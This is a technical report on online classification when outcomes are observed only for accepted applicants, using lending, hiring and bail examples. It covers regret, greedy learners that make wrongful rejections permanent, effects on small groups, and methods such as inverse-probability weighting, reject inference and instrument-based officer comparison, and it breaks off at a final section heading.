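# Online classification when outcomes are seen only for accepted applicants

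## The decision problem and the terms used to analyse it

Online classification is the task of sorting cases into two classes as they arrive, while learning from the outcomes of earlier cases. In its standard form, the learner finds out the right answer after every case. In many decisions about people, the learner sees the outcome only after an acceptance, which computer scientists call one-sided feedback, or apple tasting. A bank discovers whether a borrower repays only if it lends the money. An employer sees the work of only the people it hires, and a college never learns what grades the applicants it turned away would have earned.

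The term "apple tasting" comes from Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's 1992 conference paper, *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, whose journal version is *Apple tasting* (2000). It refers to someone sorting apples, some of them rotten, who can check an apple only by biting into it. The term is still used, for instance in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026).

Two newer terms describe the same gap. "Selective labels" describes a dataset that has outcomes only for people whom earlier decisions accepted. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the term with bail, where a defendant can fail to return to court only if a judge has released them. The term is now standard among people who evaluate a new decision system on data from the old one, as D'Amour (2025) describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. In *Neural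 Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) gave the name "bank loan problem" to the online version, in which a lender learns while making decisions and repayment is partly random.

### One round of lending

Take a lender that will decide on T applications in sequence. T is the horizon. Each round t runs as follows.

1. An applicant arrives with features xₜ, such as income and past debts. The applicant also has a label yₜ, which the lender cannot see: 1 if this person would repay a loan, 0 if not.
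2. The lender accepts (a positive prediction, ŷₜ = 1) or rejects (ŷₜ = 0). It may let a weighted coin decide.
3. After an acceptance the lender sees yₜ. After a rejection it sees nothing, then or later.
4. The lender revises its rule, or leaves it alone, and the next applicant arrives.

Step 3 treats the outcome of a loan as known immediately, although repayment takes months. Pacchiano and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and justify it on the ground that other work has already adapted online algorithms to delayed outcomes. Delay still makes the feedback less certain, because a loan that has not yet defaulted may do so later.

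The simplest way to score the lender is to charge it 1 for every mistake.

| | Label 1 (would repay) | Label 0 (would default) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 0, observed | 1, observed (false positive) |
| **Reject** | 1, not observed (false negative) | 0, not observed |

The lender learns which cell of the top row each acceptance falls in, but knows only that each rejection falls somewhere in the bottom row. It can therefore count its false positives but not its false negatives. A lender with an excellent record on the loans it made may be turning away hundreds of people who would have repaid, and its records would not show this.

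In this report, "positive" always refers to acceptance, the decision that brings feedback, as in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020). Work on criminal justice often calls reoffending the positive outcome, so a "false positive" is a person wrongly held in jail. In lending terms, that person is a false negative, someone rejected who would have succeeded. The same confusion can arise with spam filters. As *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) points out, users seldom check the messages a filter has removed, so "accepting" an email means delivering it.

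### Regret, and who chooses the applicants

A raw count of mistakes says little, since some applicant pools are much harder to judge than others. Theorists therefore compare the lender with a fixed set of classification rules, the rule class H. One example is the set of all rules of the form "accept if income is at least s", with one rule for each cutoff s. Regret is the lender's errors minus those of the best single rule in H on the same applicants:

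Regret = Σₜ 1[ŷₜ ≠ yₜ] − min over h in H of Σₜ 1[h(xₜ) ≠ yₜ]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a lender makes 140 errors on 1,000 applicants and the best income cutoff would have made 100, its regret is 40. The lender could not work out that figure itself, because both counts include outcomes it never saw. Regret is a yardstick for proofs and simulations. In the definition that Raman and colleagues use, a lender can learn H if some algorithm keeps expected regret growing more slowly than T, so that the average excess error per applicant shrinks towards zero.

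In the *realizable* setting, some rule in H makes no errors, so regret is the learner's number of mistakes. The *agnostic* setting drops this assumption. Lending is agnostic in practice, because one of two applicants with identical files may repay while the other defaults, and no rule that uses only the file can be right about both. Pacchiano and colleagues use "realizability" in a weaker sense, to mean that their family of models contains the true repayment probabilities. Individual outcomes are still random, so even the perfect model makes mistakes.

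Guarantees also depend on where the applicants come from. Bechavod and colleagues assume that each one is drawn independently from a fixed population that the lender does not know, so early applicants provide information about later ones. Raman and colleagues allow any sequence of applicants and ask for a bound that holds on the worst one, averaging only over the lender's own random choices. In this setting, an adversary is said to pick the applicants. The adversary stands for anything that makes next year's applicants unlike this year's, such as a recession, a new product or a rival's advertising. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* notes that under one-sided feedback the learner and the adversary work from different histories, because only the adversary knows what the rejected applicants would have done.

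Pacchiano and colleagues take a middle position. They let the mix of applicants change in any way, but assume that the chance of repayment for a given set of features stays fixed. For example, a bank that has handled only loans under $1,000 may start receiving requests for larger ones. For credit, this looks more realistic than assuming a fixed population, though a recession would break this assumption too.

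### How much a rejection hides

Under *full information* the learner sees the label after every decision. Under *bandit feedback*, named after slot machines, it sees only the loss from the action it took. With the error table above, bandit feedback would give a lender far more information than it has. Binary classification has only two labels, so finding out whether a prediction was right reveals the label. A lender told that a rejection was a mistake, for example, would know that the applicant would have repaid. Bandit feedback on errors therefore amounts to full information.

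| Feedback | After an acceptance | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | the label | the label |
| Bandit, on errors | own error, hence the label | own error, hence the label |
| One-sided | the label | nothing |

One-sided feedback is less informative than both, and what the lender learns depends on its decision. Bechavod and Roth (2022) explain in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* that accepting an applicant reveals the loss from accepting and the loss from rejecting, while rejecting an applicant leaves the lender with a loss it cannot observe. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) accordingly calls acceptance the revealing action and rejection the blind action.

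This makes apple tasting a small case of a general theory, partial monitoring, in which a matrix specifies what a player sees after each move. Results from that theory do not automatically apply here. Raman and colleagues point out that some of its best-known theorems measure regret against a single fixed action, which for a lender would mean accepting everybody or rejecting everybody. The best rule in H is a different benchmark, because a rule can accept some applicants and reject others.

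### Counting errors and counting profit

A lender cares about profit, which is scored differently from classification errors. In the bank loan problem, a repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 1, and a rejection earns 0 whoever the applicant was. The lender therefore always knows its own payoff, which seems to contradict the claim that losses from rejections are unobserved.

The two ways of scoring nevertheless give the same regret, because subtracting 1 from the losses for both accepting and rejecting whenever the label is 1 turns the error table into the other table.

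| | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 |
| **Reject** | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

Rejection now always costs 0. Acceptance costs −1, a gain, if the applicant repays and +1 if not, which is the profit table with its signs reversed. The subtraction depends on the applicant's label and not on the lender's decision, so it lowers every rule's total cost by the number of good applicants in the sequence. Regret is a difference between these totals, so it does not change.

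In the earlier example, suppose that 700 of the 1,000 applicants would repay, and that the lender's 140 errors were 60 false positives and 80 false negatives. The lender made 620 good loans and 60 bad ones, for a profit of 560. The best rule, with 100 errors, earns 700 − 100 = 600. The gap between the lender and the best rule is 40, whether measured in errors or in profit.

Bechavod and colleagues use the mirror image of this identity, adding 1 to both losses whenever the label is 0, so that the loss from a rejection is always 1. The lender then knows the altered loss after every decision, so it can run an algorithm for *contextual bandits* (bandit problems with features) on these losses. If that algorithm guarantees regret R(T), the lender's regret in errors is at most 2R(T); the factor 2 comes from rescaling the losses to lie between 0 and 1. This gives the lender no new information. The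 loss after a rejection is a constant known in advance, and the lender still does not learn how an acceptance would have turned out.

In credit, the gain on a repaid loan rarely equals the loss on a default. If a repaid loan earns 10, a default loses 90, and the applicant repays with probability p, the expected profit from accepting is 10p − 90(1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds 0.9. This threshold is the break-even probability c, which equals the loss on a default divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on a repaid loan. If the gain and loss are rescaled to add up to 1, a repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default loses c, and the expected profit from accepting is p − c.

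In terms of errors, a false positive now has a loss of c and a false negative a loss of 1 − c. Subtracting 1 − c from the losses for both accepting and rejecting whenever the label is 1 again makes the loss for rejecting zero and the loss for accepting c − y. So regret in weighted errors equals regret in profit for any c, and c = ½ gives the plain error count at half scale. A lender with these margins that minimised its unweighted number of errors would accept applicants with a 70 percent chance of repaying, and lose an average of 20 on each.

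Rejecting a good applicant may cause a further loss, such as when the customer goes to a competitor for good. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes such a loss in its model of a chatbot with limited memory, which must choose which facts about its user to store and gets no feedback on whether a discarded fact would have been useful. The model assigns a gain to storing a useful fact, a penalty to storing a useless one and a separate penalty to discarding a useful one. Storing a fact is right when the probability of later use is at least the penalty for storing a useless fact divided by the sum of all three amounts. If losing a good customer cost the lender in the earlier example 20, its break-even probability would drop from 0.9 to 90/120, or 0.75.

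### Making seen outcomes stand in for unseen ones

A lender sees a skewed sample of the outcomes it needs because it chose which applicants to accept. If it chose partly at random and knows each applicant's probability of acceptance, it can correct the skew by *inverse-probability weighting*, which counts an outcome 1/p times if it had probability p of being seen. An applicant with a 0.1 chance of acceptance who gets a loan counts ten times, once for themselves and nine times for similar applicants who were rejected.

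In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loan applicants, 500 are salaried and 500 are self-employed. Each salaried applicant has a 0.9 chance of acceptance, and 90 percent of them would repay. Each self-employed applicant has a 0.1 chance, and 60 percent would repay. On average, the lender makes 450 loans to salaried applicants, of which 405 are repaid, and 50 to self-employed applicants, of which 30 are repaid. The observed repayment rate is therefore 435 in 500, or 87 percent. Weighting each repaid loan by the inverse of the applicant's chance of acceptance gives 405/0.9 = 450 for the salaried and 30/0.1 = 300 for the self-employed. The total is 750 in 1,000, which matches the true rate of 75 percent for the whole pool.

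An outcome y enters the sum as y/p with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so its average contribution is y. The lender can also use this weighting to estimate the profit of a rule it has never used, by adding up (y − c)/p over the accepted applicants whom that rule would also accept.

The correction is right on average but can be far off in any one sample. Three extra repayments among the 50 self-employed borrowers would raise the estimate for the whole pool by three percentage points, compared with a third of a point for three extra among the salaried. For a single good applicant accepted with probability p, the variance of the weighted outcome is (1 − p)/p, which is 9 at p = 0.1 and 99 at p = 0.01. Bechavod and colleagues limit this variance by giving each decision a minimum probability in every round, however unpromising an applicant looks.

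Weighting fails at p = 0, because no weight can recover an outcome that is never observed. It therefore requires *overlap*, which means that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. A lender ensures overlap through *exploration*, accepting some people its current estimate would reject in order to observe their outcomes. A *greedy* learner accepts exactly the applicants its estimate favours, without exploring, and retrains on the results. Each acceptance probability is therefore either 1 or 0, and a mistaken rejection can last indefinitely.

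## How training on accepted applicants makes wrong rejections permanent

A greedy lender that wrongly accepts a group of applicants will record their defaults and lower its next estimate for the group. But if it wrongly rejects the group, it makes no loans and gets no new data, so its estimate stays the same. Pacchiano and colleagues describe this as a self-fulfilling loop, because the applicants who could correct the model never enter its training data.

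### An example with five past loans

Suppose members of a group repay 70 percent of the time, and a repaid loan earns as much as a default loses. The break-even repayment probability is then 50 percent, so the lender should accept the whole group. The lender does not know the repayment rate. It starts with five past outcomes from the group and accepts members only while more than half of the outcomes it has seen are repayments.

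The chance that at most two of the five borrowers repaid is

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ = 0.0024 + 0.0284 + 0.1323 = 0.1631.

About one lender in six therefore starts with a record that makes the group look unprofitable. It rejects the group's next applicant, which leaves its record at the same five outcomes, so it rejects every later applicant from the group too. Rejecting is a mistake for 70 percent of these applicants and accepting would be a mistake for 30 percent, so the lender makes 0.4 more expected errors per applicant than if it accepted them all.

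A second group repays only 30 percent of the time, so the lender should reject it. The lender wrongly accepts it if at least three of five past borrowers repaid, and by symmetry the chance of this is also 16.3 percent. But each new loan is more likely to default than to be repaid, so on average the lender makes only about 3.5 further loans before repayments stop outnumbering defaults.

| | Group repaying 70% | Group repaying 30% |
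|---|---|---|
| Right decision | accept | reject |
| Chance that five outcomes mislead the lender | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| New outcomes after the mistake | none | about 3.5 on average |
| Extra errors over the next 1,000 applicants | 400 | about 1.4 |

The 16.3 percent figure understates the risk to the good group, because a lender that starts well can still stop lending later. With three repayments and two defaults, one more default makes the record even and the lending stops. If repayments lead defaults by m, the chance that the lead ever disappears is (0.3/0.7)ᵐ, which is 43 percent for a lead of one and 8 percent for a lead of three. Across all possible starting records, this lender has a 32.6 percent chance of eventually shutting out a group it should accept. Most of that risk comes early, because the lead tends to grow with each loan.

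*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact criterion for traps like this one. Its greedy learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, and has a list of candidate models, one of which is true. The paper defines a *decoy* as a false model that ranks an inferior option highest but correctly predicts that option's average payoff. A learner that adopts a decoy keeps choosing the inferior option and keeps getting the payoff the decoy predicts.

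In the lending example, with a gain or loss of 1 per loan, accepting a member of the good group is worth 0.4 on average. Under the false model "30 percent repay", accepting is worth −0.4, so the lender rejects and receives the payoff of 0 that the model predicts, which makes the model a decoy. For the bad group, the false model "70 percent repay" leads the lender to accept and expect a gain of 0.4 per loan, but the average loss of 0.4 reveals the error. Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy learner's regret grows only logarithmically with T when a finite list of models contains no decoy. They also prove that when there is a decoy, a greedy learner starting from a single outcome per option has some chance, possibly very small, of choosing the inferior option forever, and its expected regret grows in proportion to T. The theorem assumes noisy payoffs from every option, whereas a rejection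 always pays exactly zero, so its numerical bounds do not apply directly to lending.

### What accepted data can and cannot show

Lenders usually fit a model to many features instead of keeping a tally for each group. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, write down the distribution of the data that such a lender collects. Let P(x) be the share of applicants with features x, including any group membership, and let P(y | x) be the probability that such an applicant has label y. If a policy π accepts these applicants with probability π(x), the labelled data follow

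P_π(x, y) = P(y | x) · π(x) · P(x) / A,

where A is the overall acceptance rate.

The policy changes the mix of applicants in the data but does not change P(y | x). Accepted applicants repay at the same rate as rejected applicants with identical features would have. This holds only if the lender based its decisions only on x. It fails if a loan officer also relied on an impression from an interview, which is one of the difficulties in using past records.

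With enough data, the lender can learn the repayment rate for every kind of applicant it sometimes accepts. For kinds it never accepts, overlap fails (π(x) = 0), and the model's predictions are extrapolated from data on other applicants.

Kilbertus and colleagues turn this into a result about retraining in their Proposition 1. The lender uses deterministic threshold rules, accepting exactly those applicants whose predicted repayment probability is at least the break-even value c. Suppose that a set V of applicants, making up a positive share of the population, has a true repayment probability of at least c, but a probability below c in the data that the initial policy produced. In the proof, this second condition means that the initial policy rejected everyone in V. Under these conditions, at least one of the models that perform best on the accepted data performs strictly worse on the whole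 population than the best model for that population, where performance is profit minus an optional penalty for treating groups differently.

The accepted data includes nobody from V, so a model's score on that data does not depend on how it treats V. If any model with the top score is altered to reject all of V, it still has the top score. A lender that picks the altered model will keep turning away profitable customers.

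The result covers only one of the top-scoring models. A lender might pick another that happens to accept V, and would then discover V's value, but nothing in its data favors that model. The proposition also doesn't quantify the loss. Kilbertus and colleagues note that lowering the initial threshold doesn't solve the problem, since any hard cutoff leaves some people whose outcomes the lender never learns. That is true, but the lender loses nothing by rejecting those people if they really are bad risks.

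Kilbertus and colleagues used a simulation to show how much a bank's initial cutoff can matter. It uses FICO credit scores, the most common in American lending, with a population of 80 percent white and 20 percent black applicants and a new bank that breaks even at a 70 percent repayment rate. For each initial cutoff between 500 and 800, they drew 10,000 scores, fitted a logistic regression to the repayments the bank would have observed, and tested the resulting rule on a million simulated applicants. Initial cutoffs of 650 or more led to almost useless rules, while lenient ones led to nearly optimal rules. They attribute the failures to the imperfect model and hold that collecting more data above the same cutoff would not have helped. The harsh cutoffs equalised acceptance rates between the two groups, so an audit that checked only those rates would have missed the problem.

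Retraining many times may not help either. Suppose the first rule rejects everyone the best rule rejects and some good applicants as well, and the retraining in round t has at most a probability δₜ of producing a rule that accepts anyone the previous rule would have rejected. Kilbertus and colleagues show that the chance of having reached the best rule is then at most the sum of the δₜ. For 20 retrainings with δₜ at 1 percent each, the chance is at most 20 percent. The δₜ are small for algorithms that revise a rule only in response to errors in the training data. If all the accepted applicants repaid, the rule made no errors in the data, so the algorithm keeps it even if it is overcautious. Logistic regression, by contrast, refits its whole curve to each new dataset and can end up accepting people it used to reject.

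### Retraining that moves as far as possible from the right answer

Logistic regression can also move in the wrong direction, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows with an example. The paper mainly studies populations that react to a model and proposes a robust form of retraining for them, but the population in this example never changes.

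Every applicant has a single feature x, which is −1 for 90 percent of applicants and 1 for the other 10 percent. All applicants would repay. The model gives each applicant the score θx, estimates the probability of repayment as σ(θx) = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and accepts if the score is at least 0. The coefficient θ can be any value from 0 to a maximum B.

If the lender could see every outcome, it would choose θ to minimise the average logistic loss,

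0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of this expression is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least ½ in the permitted range, the loss rises with θ and is smallest at θ = 0. Every applicant then has a score of 0, so the lender accepts them all and makes no errors.

If the lender starts with any positive θ, however small, it accepts only the applicants with x = 1, all of whom repay. The loss on these data is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so a single retraining moves the coefficient to B, at the opposite end of the permitted range from the full-data solution. The lender rejects the other 90 percent of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and none of its loans has defaulted.

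A lender that started at exactly θ = 0 would accept everybody, see every outcome and stay at θ = 0. Both endpoints are therefore stable, and the starting rule decides which one the lender reaches. The example is artificial in that no value of θ lets the model predict that both kinds of applicant will probably repay. It proves that retraining on accepted applicants can go this badly wrong, but not that it usually does.

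### Small groups and excluded groups

A group's risk of being permanently rejected by mistake depends heavily on how many of its outcomes the lender already has. A group that repays 70 percent of the time has a 16.3 percent chance of looking unprofitable at the start if the lender has five past outcomes, but only a 1.7 percent chance if it has 25. If a minority group has five past loans and the majority has 25, the minority is more than nine times as likely to look unprofitable at the start, even though both repay at that rate and the lender applies the same rule to both.

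Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, find the same mechanism in a model of hiring. Firms hire in turn, each from a pool of candidates, using what earlier hires have revealed about how observable traits relate to skill. No firm is prejudiced, but each is short-lived and cares only about its own hire. With some probability, a large early estimation error makes minority workers look less skilled than they are. A minority candidate then seldom looks like the best one available, even when he is, so firms keep hiring from the majority and the estimate for the minority hardly improves. Komiyama and Noda call this *perpetual underestimation*. They show that when the groups are equally skilled, it comes with regret that grows in proportion to the number of hires, so employers lose as well as workers.

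A lender that has refused everyone in a group has no repayment outcomes for that group, so its model has to guess whether they would repay. If the guess is pessimistic, the lender keeps refusing them and never gets the outcomes that could show the guess was wrong. An optimistic guess leads to loans, and their outcomes correct the model if it was wrong. A model that ignores group membership applies what it learned from other applicants to the excluded group. This helps if features predict repayment in the same way for both, but misleads the lender if they don't.

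So small or excluded groups are at greater risk, but they do not always do worse. How far a group's repayment rate is from the break-even point can matter more than the number of past loans. A group that repays 95 percent of the time has about a 0.1 percent chance of looking unprofitable after five outcomes. A group that repays 55 percent of the time has a 31 percent chance even after 25, though wrongly rejecting one of its members costs the lender less. Data from other groups can also protect a small group if the lender estimates one set of coefficients for everybody and that shared model is correct.

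### When greedy learning works

There is good evidence that greedy learners often recover from wrong rejections. In *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, Sculley (2007) compared methods for spam filtering and similar one-sided problems, including the apple-tasting method of Helmbold and colleagues, which accepts some extra cases to obtain their labels. Unmodified margin-based greedy learners could do significantly better than apple tasting, even when one class was rare. The extra acceptances provided more labels than the learner needed.

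However, the effect of one-sided feedback depended on the type of learner. It could badly impair the Perceptron, a classic algorithm that changes its weights only after a mistake. With this feedback, the Perceptron can correct only wrong acceptances, so every correction pushes it towards rejecting similar cases. A margin-based learner, such as a support vector machine, also adjusts after correct decisions that were close. When it delivers a borderline message that turns out to be wanted, it moves its boundary outwards and delivers more messages like it, which amounts to a little exploration. This approach suits spam filtering because a message's contents nearly determine whether it is spam. Loan outcomes are much noisier, so a few unlucky defaults can move the boundary inwards.

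Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that natural variety among applicants can take the place of deliberate exploration. They assume that applicants come from a fixed population and that each of two options has an average payoff that is a linear function of the features. Their main condition, *covariate diversity*, requires some λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

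smallest eigenvalue of E[ x xᵀ · 1(xᵀu ≥ 0) ] ≥ λ₀.

Each u defines a rule that accepts an applicant if the weighted sum xᵀu is at least 0. The matrix describes how the features of the people accepted under that rule spread around zero, and its smallest eigenvalue measures the spread in the direction where it is weakest. The condition therefore requires every linear rule, however wrong, to accept enough people with varied enough features to reveal all the coefficients. If features are also bounded and not too many applicants fall near the true decision boundary, greedy regret grows like log T, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve in this setting.

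A model with one feature shows why this works. Suppose predicted profit is βx, where x is an applicant's income relative to the average. A lender that has the sign of β wrong accepts people with below-average incomes, and their defaults reveal the mistake. Whatever value β takes, the lender accepts somebody. With a constant added, predicted profit is a + βx, and if a is negative enough, the lender rejects everyone and learns nothing more. Bastani and colleagues point out that a constant term violates their condition. This is a serious restriction for credit, where models normally include a constant to represent the base rate of repayment.

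They show that a greedy learner still has some chance of succeeding without covariate diversity, and that this chance improves with more initial data, less noise and larger differences between the options. They also propose a safeguard, Greedy-First, which starts greedy and tracks the smallest eigenvalue in the data it has collected for each option. If that eigenvalue grows too slowly, the algorithm begins to explore. A lender could run a similar check using only the features of the applicants it accepted, without knowing how any rejected applicant would have turned out.

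Bastani and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bietti and colleagues, in which a greedy algorithm beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. This is evidence that exploration isn't always necessary, but the experiment used ordinary bandit feedback, which is more informative than the feedback a lender receives.

*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) weakens the assumption of a fixed population. In its model, an adversary picks every candidate's features in every round, and small random noise then shifts them. If one set of coefficients applies to all candidates, a greedy learner needs no starting data, and its regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound gets worse as the noise shrinks. An employer that must fill one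 vacancy in each round fits this case quite well, because it always sees the outcome of a hire.

If each option has its own coefficients, the learner needs some initial observations of every option. The number required depends on the size of the noise and of the coefficients, but not on how many rounds follow. Kannan and colleagues show that with too few initial observations, regret in some simple cases grows in proportion to T with constant probability. An employer that estimates a separate model for each group of candidates would need starting data on each group. Lending is also closer to this harder case, since a lender can always reject, and rejecting has its own fixed payoff.

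### Where lending and hiring may break the conditions

Under a hard eligibility rule, even a varied pool of applicants produces no outcomes for the people the rule excludes, such as those with credit scores below a bank's cutoff of 600 or those without the degree an employer requires. Coarse data cause a milder version of the same problem. Applicants with little credit history may have identical records, so a model that rejects one of them rejects them all.

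The guarantee also requires the model to be correct. The two-point example from Valdrighi and colleagues satisfies the diversity inequality with λ₀ = 0.1, because any rule based on θ accepts at least the 10 percent of applicants with x = 1. Retraining still fails, because a line through zero cannot represent a population in which everybody repays. Flexible models avoid such misfits but lose the guarantee, which depends on using outcomes in one region to estimate coefficients that apply everywhere. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning fails in almost all cases if the learner assumes only that payoffs change gradually with the features.

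Finally, these theorems assume that the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same. If it changes, a correct rejection can become a permanent mistake. Suppose a greedy lender correctly stops lending to restaurant owners during a recession. When the economy recovers, most of them would repay, but the lender still has only the recession's outcomes for them and keeps rejecting them.

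## Estimating the outcomes of rejected applicants from past records

A lender unwilling to make experimental loans can still study its old files. Suppose it accepted 60 percent of past applicants and 80 percent of them repaid. Borrowers who repaid then make up 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent of all applicants. If none of the rejected 40 percent would have repaid, the repayment rate for the whole pool is 48 percent, and if all of them would have, it is 88 percent.

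The gap between these bounds equals the share of applicants rejected, here 40 percentage points. More records from the same officers will not shrink it. In the two-point example from Valdrighi and colleagues, the lender accepts only 10 percent of applicants and all of them repay, so the records are consistent with any overall repayment rate from 10 to 100 percent.

### Narrowing the range with assumptions

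If the lender assumes that rejected applicants are no better risks than accepted ones, the upper bound falls from 88 to 80 percent. This assumption requires only that its officers did no worse than picking at random. Assuming that the rejected are exactly as good as the accepted gives a single figure of 80 percent, but implies that the officers had no skill.

Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses an assumption that a lender can tighten or loosen. The odds of repayment are p/(1 − p), so a repayment rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. Mansouri sets a number Γ, at least 1, and assumes that the odds for unobserved cases are at most Γ times higher or lower than the odds for observed cases with the same features. If accepted applicants repay at rate p, the rate for the rejected then lies between

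p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

The table applies this to the example, treating all applicants as having identical files.

| Limit on the odds | Repayment rate of the rejected | Repayment rate of the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Γ = 2 | 66.7% to 88.9% | 74.7% to 83.6% |
| Γ = 5 | 44.4% to 95.2% | 65.8% to 86.1% |
| no limit | 0% to 100% | 48% to 88% |

Even a fairly loose limit helps a lot. But the lender can't determine the right Γ from the records, so it has to choose Γ using outside knowledge, such as how much officers learn from interviews.

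### Missing overlap and hidden information

Two separate problems prevent the lender from getting an exact answer. The first is a lack of overlap, which occurs when officers never accepted some kinds of applicant. The second is hidden information, which is anything missing from the data that influenced the officers and also predicts repayment. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, state the two together, writing X for the features on file and U for the factors that only the officer saw. A lender that had both X and U could correct its records if every combination of them had some chance of acceptance and if acceptance were unrelated to repayment among applicants with the same X and U, but the lender has only X.

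Overlap can fail even without hidden information. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that the people who made the past decisions were trying to predict the same outcome as the model, so the cases they found easy to reject never got a label. Some rejections are also automatic. In New Hampshire, for example, an arrest for murder can make a defendant ineligible for release before trial.

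Recording more data about each applicant can reduce hidden information, but it often makes overlap worse, because more detailed descriptions leave more kinds of applicant whom nobody accepted.

### Weighting and reject inference

To use inverse-probability weighting on past records, a lender has to estimate each applicant's chance of acceptance, usually by fitting a model that predicts the officers' decisions from the recorded features.

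Information that the loan officer used but didn't record makes those estimates wrong in a way the lender can't detect. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. Fifty of them impress the officer at interview, and 90 percent of these would repay. Of the other fifty, 50 percent would repay, so the true repayment rate is 70 percent. The officer accepts 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, which makes 45 + 5 = 50 loans, of which 40.5 + 2.5 = 43 are repaid on average. Based on the files, everyone had a 0.5 chance of acceptance, so weighting by the inverse of that chance counts each loan twice and gives a repayment rate of 86 percent. Weighting with the officer's real probabilities would have given the correct 40.5/0.9 + 2.5/0.1 = 70 repayments, but the lender has no record of who impressed the officer.

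Overlap is weak when officers apply something close to a fixed cutoff. Many applicants then have an acceptance probability near 0, where weighted estimates are least stable.

Credit scoring has its own methods for this problem, called *reject inference*, which estimate outcomes for rejected applicants and add these applicants to the training data. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two versions that extrapolate from accepted applicants. Both begin by fitting a model of repayment to the accepted applicants. One version uses the model's predictions as outcomes for rejected applicants and keeps the real outcomes of accepted ones. The other uses predictions for everyone, which reduces the effect of luck on individual outcomes. In both versions, the lender then trains its final scoring rule on all applicants.

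Predicted outcomes can improve a scoring rule, even though they contain no new facts about the rejected applicants, because a separate model makes the predictions. That model can be flexible, like the random forests that Coston and colleagues used. The scoring rule is often a simple linear one that cannot fit every kind of applicant well, and training it on the full pool makes it fit the applicants it will be used to score.

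Reject inference of this kind makes the same two assumptions as weighting. Where overlap is weak, weighting gives unstable estimates, which at least let the lender see that there is a problem. Extrapolation gives smooth predictions that seem precise for applicants unlike anyone the lender has accepted, and the lender cannot check those predictions using data on accepted applicants.

### Comparing strict and lenient officers

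Hidden information is less of a problem if applicants are assigned to officers at random. Suppose a strict officer accepts 60 of every 100 applicants, of whom 48 repay, and a lenient one accepts 80, of whom 62 repay. Random assignment gives both officers the same mix of applicants on average, including in traits missing from the files.

The strict officer's record shows that the pool's repayment rate is between 48 and 88 percent. The lenient officer's record for the same pool narrows that range to between 62 and 82 percent, since 62 applicants repaid and 18 defaulted.

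Random assignment also shows which officer makes fewer errors, even though neither officer's total is known. If G of every 100 applicants would repay, the strict officer makes 12 false positives and G − 48 false negatives, and the lenient one makes 18 and G − 62. The lenient officer therefore makes (G − 36) − (G − 44) = 8 fewer errors, whatever G is. D'Amour likewise notes that a randomised trial can estimate the difference between two AI systems in use, whereas records give only bounds on the performance of a system that has never made decisions.

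*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced *contraction*, which can partly evaluate a model that has never been used, without estimating any missing outcomes. It starts with the lenient officer's 80 borrowers and removes the 20 whom the model rates as riskiest. If 10 of those 20 defaulted, 8 defaults remain among 60 loans. The strict officer had 12 defaults among 60 loans, so the model did better at the same acceptance rate.

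Contraction tests the model combined with the lenient officer's decisions, because everyone the officer rejected stays rejected. The model alone might have accepted some of those 20 applicants, and nobody knows how they would have turned out. Contraction also cannot assess acceptance rates above 80 percent, and it is unreliable if the lenient officer handled few cases.

Chen and colleagues treat the assignment of officers as an *instrument*, the econometric term for something that shifts a decision without otherwise being linked to the outcome. Let Z identify the officer, let D be 1 for an acceptance, and let DY be 1 for an accepted applicant who repaid. Under an extra condition, the repayment rate of applicants with features x is exactly

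P(y = 1 | x) = Cov(DY, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x).

With two officers, this is the extra repayments divided by the extra loans, or (62 − 48)/(80 − 60) = 70 percent. If the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, 70 percent is the repayment rate of the 20 applicants on whom they differ. The extra condition is, roughly, that the applicants on whom officers differ are no better or worse risks than the rest. In the example, the whole pool's repayment rate is 70 percent only if exactly 8 of the 20 applicants rejected by both officers would have repaid, since the other 80 account for 62 repayments.

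Chen and colleagues call this condition too strong. For cases where it fails, they derive bounds like those above for each kind of applicant and train a classifier to do as well as possible in the worst case the bounds allow.

All of these comparisons require either that files be assigned to officers at random or that the data include whatever determined the assignment. Without such data, they fail if, for instance, a bank sends difficult files to its senior officers. They also provide little information if the officers are equally strict, and none about applicants whom every officer would reject.

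### Using experts' agreement

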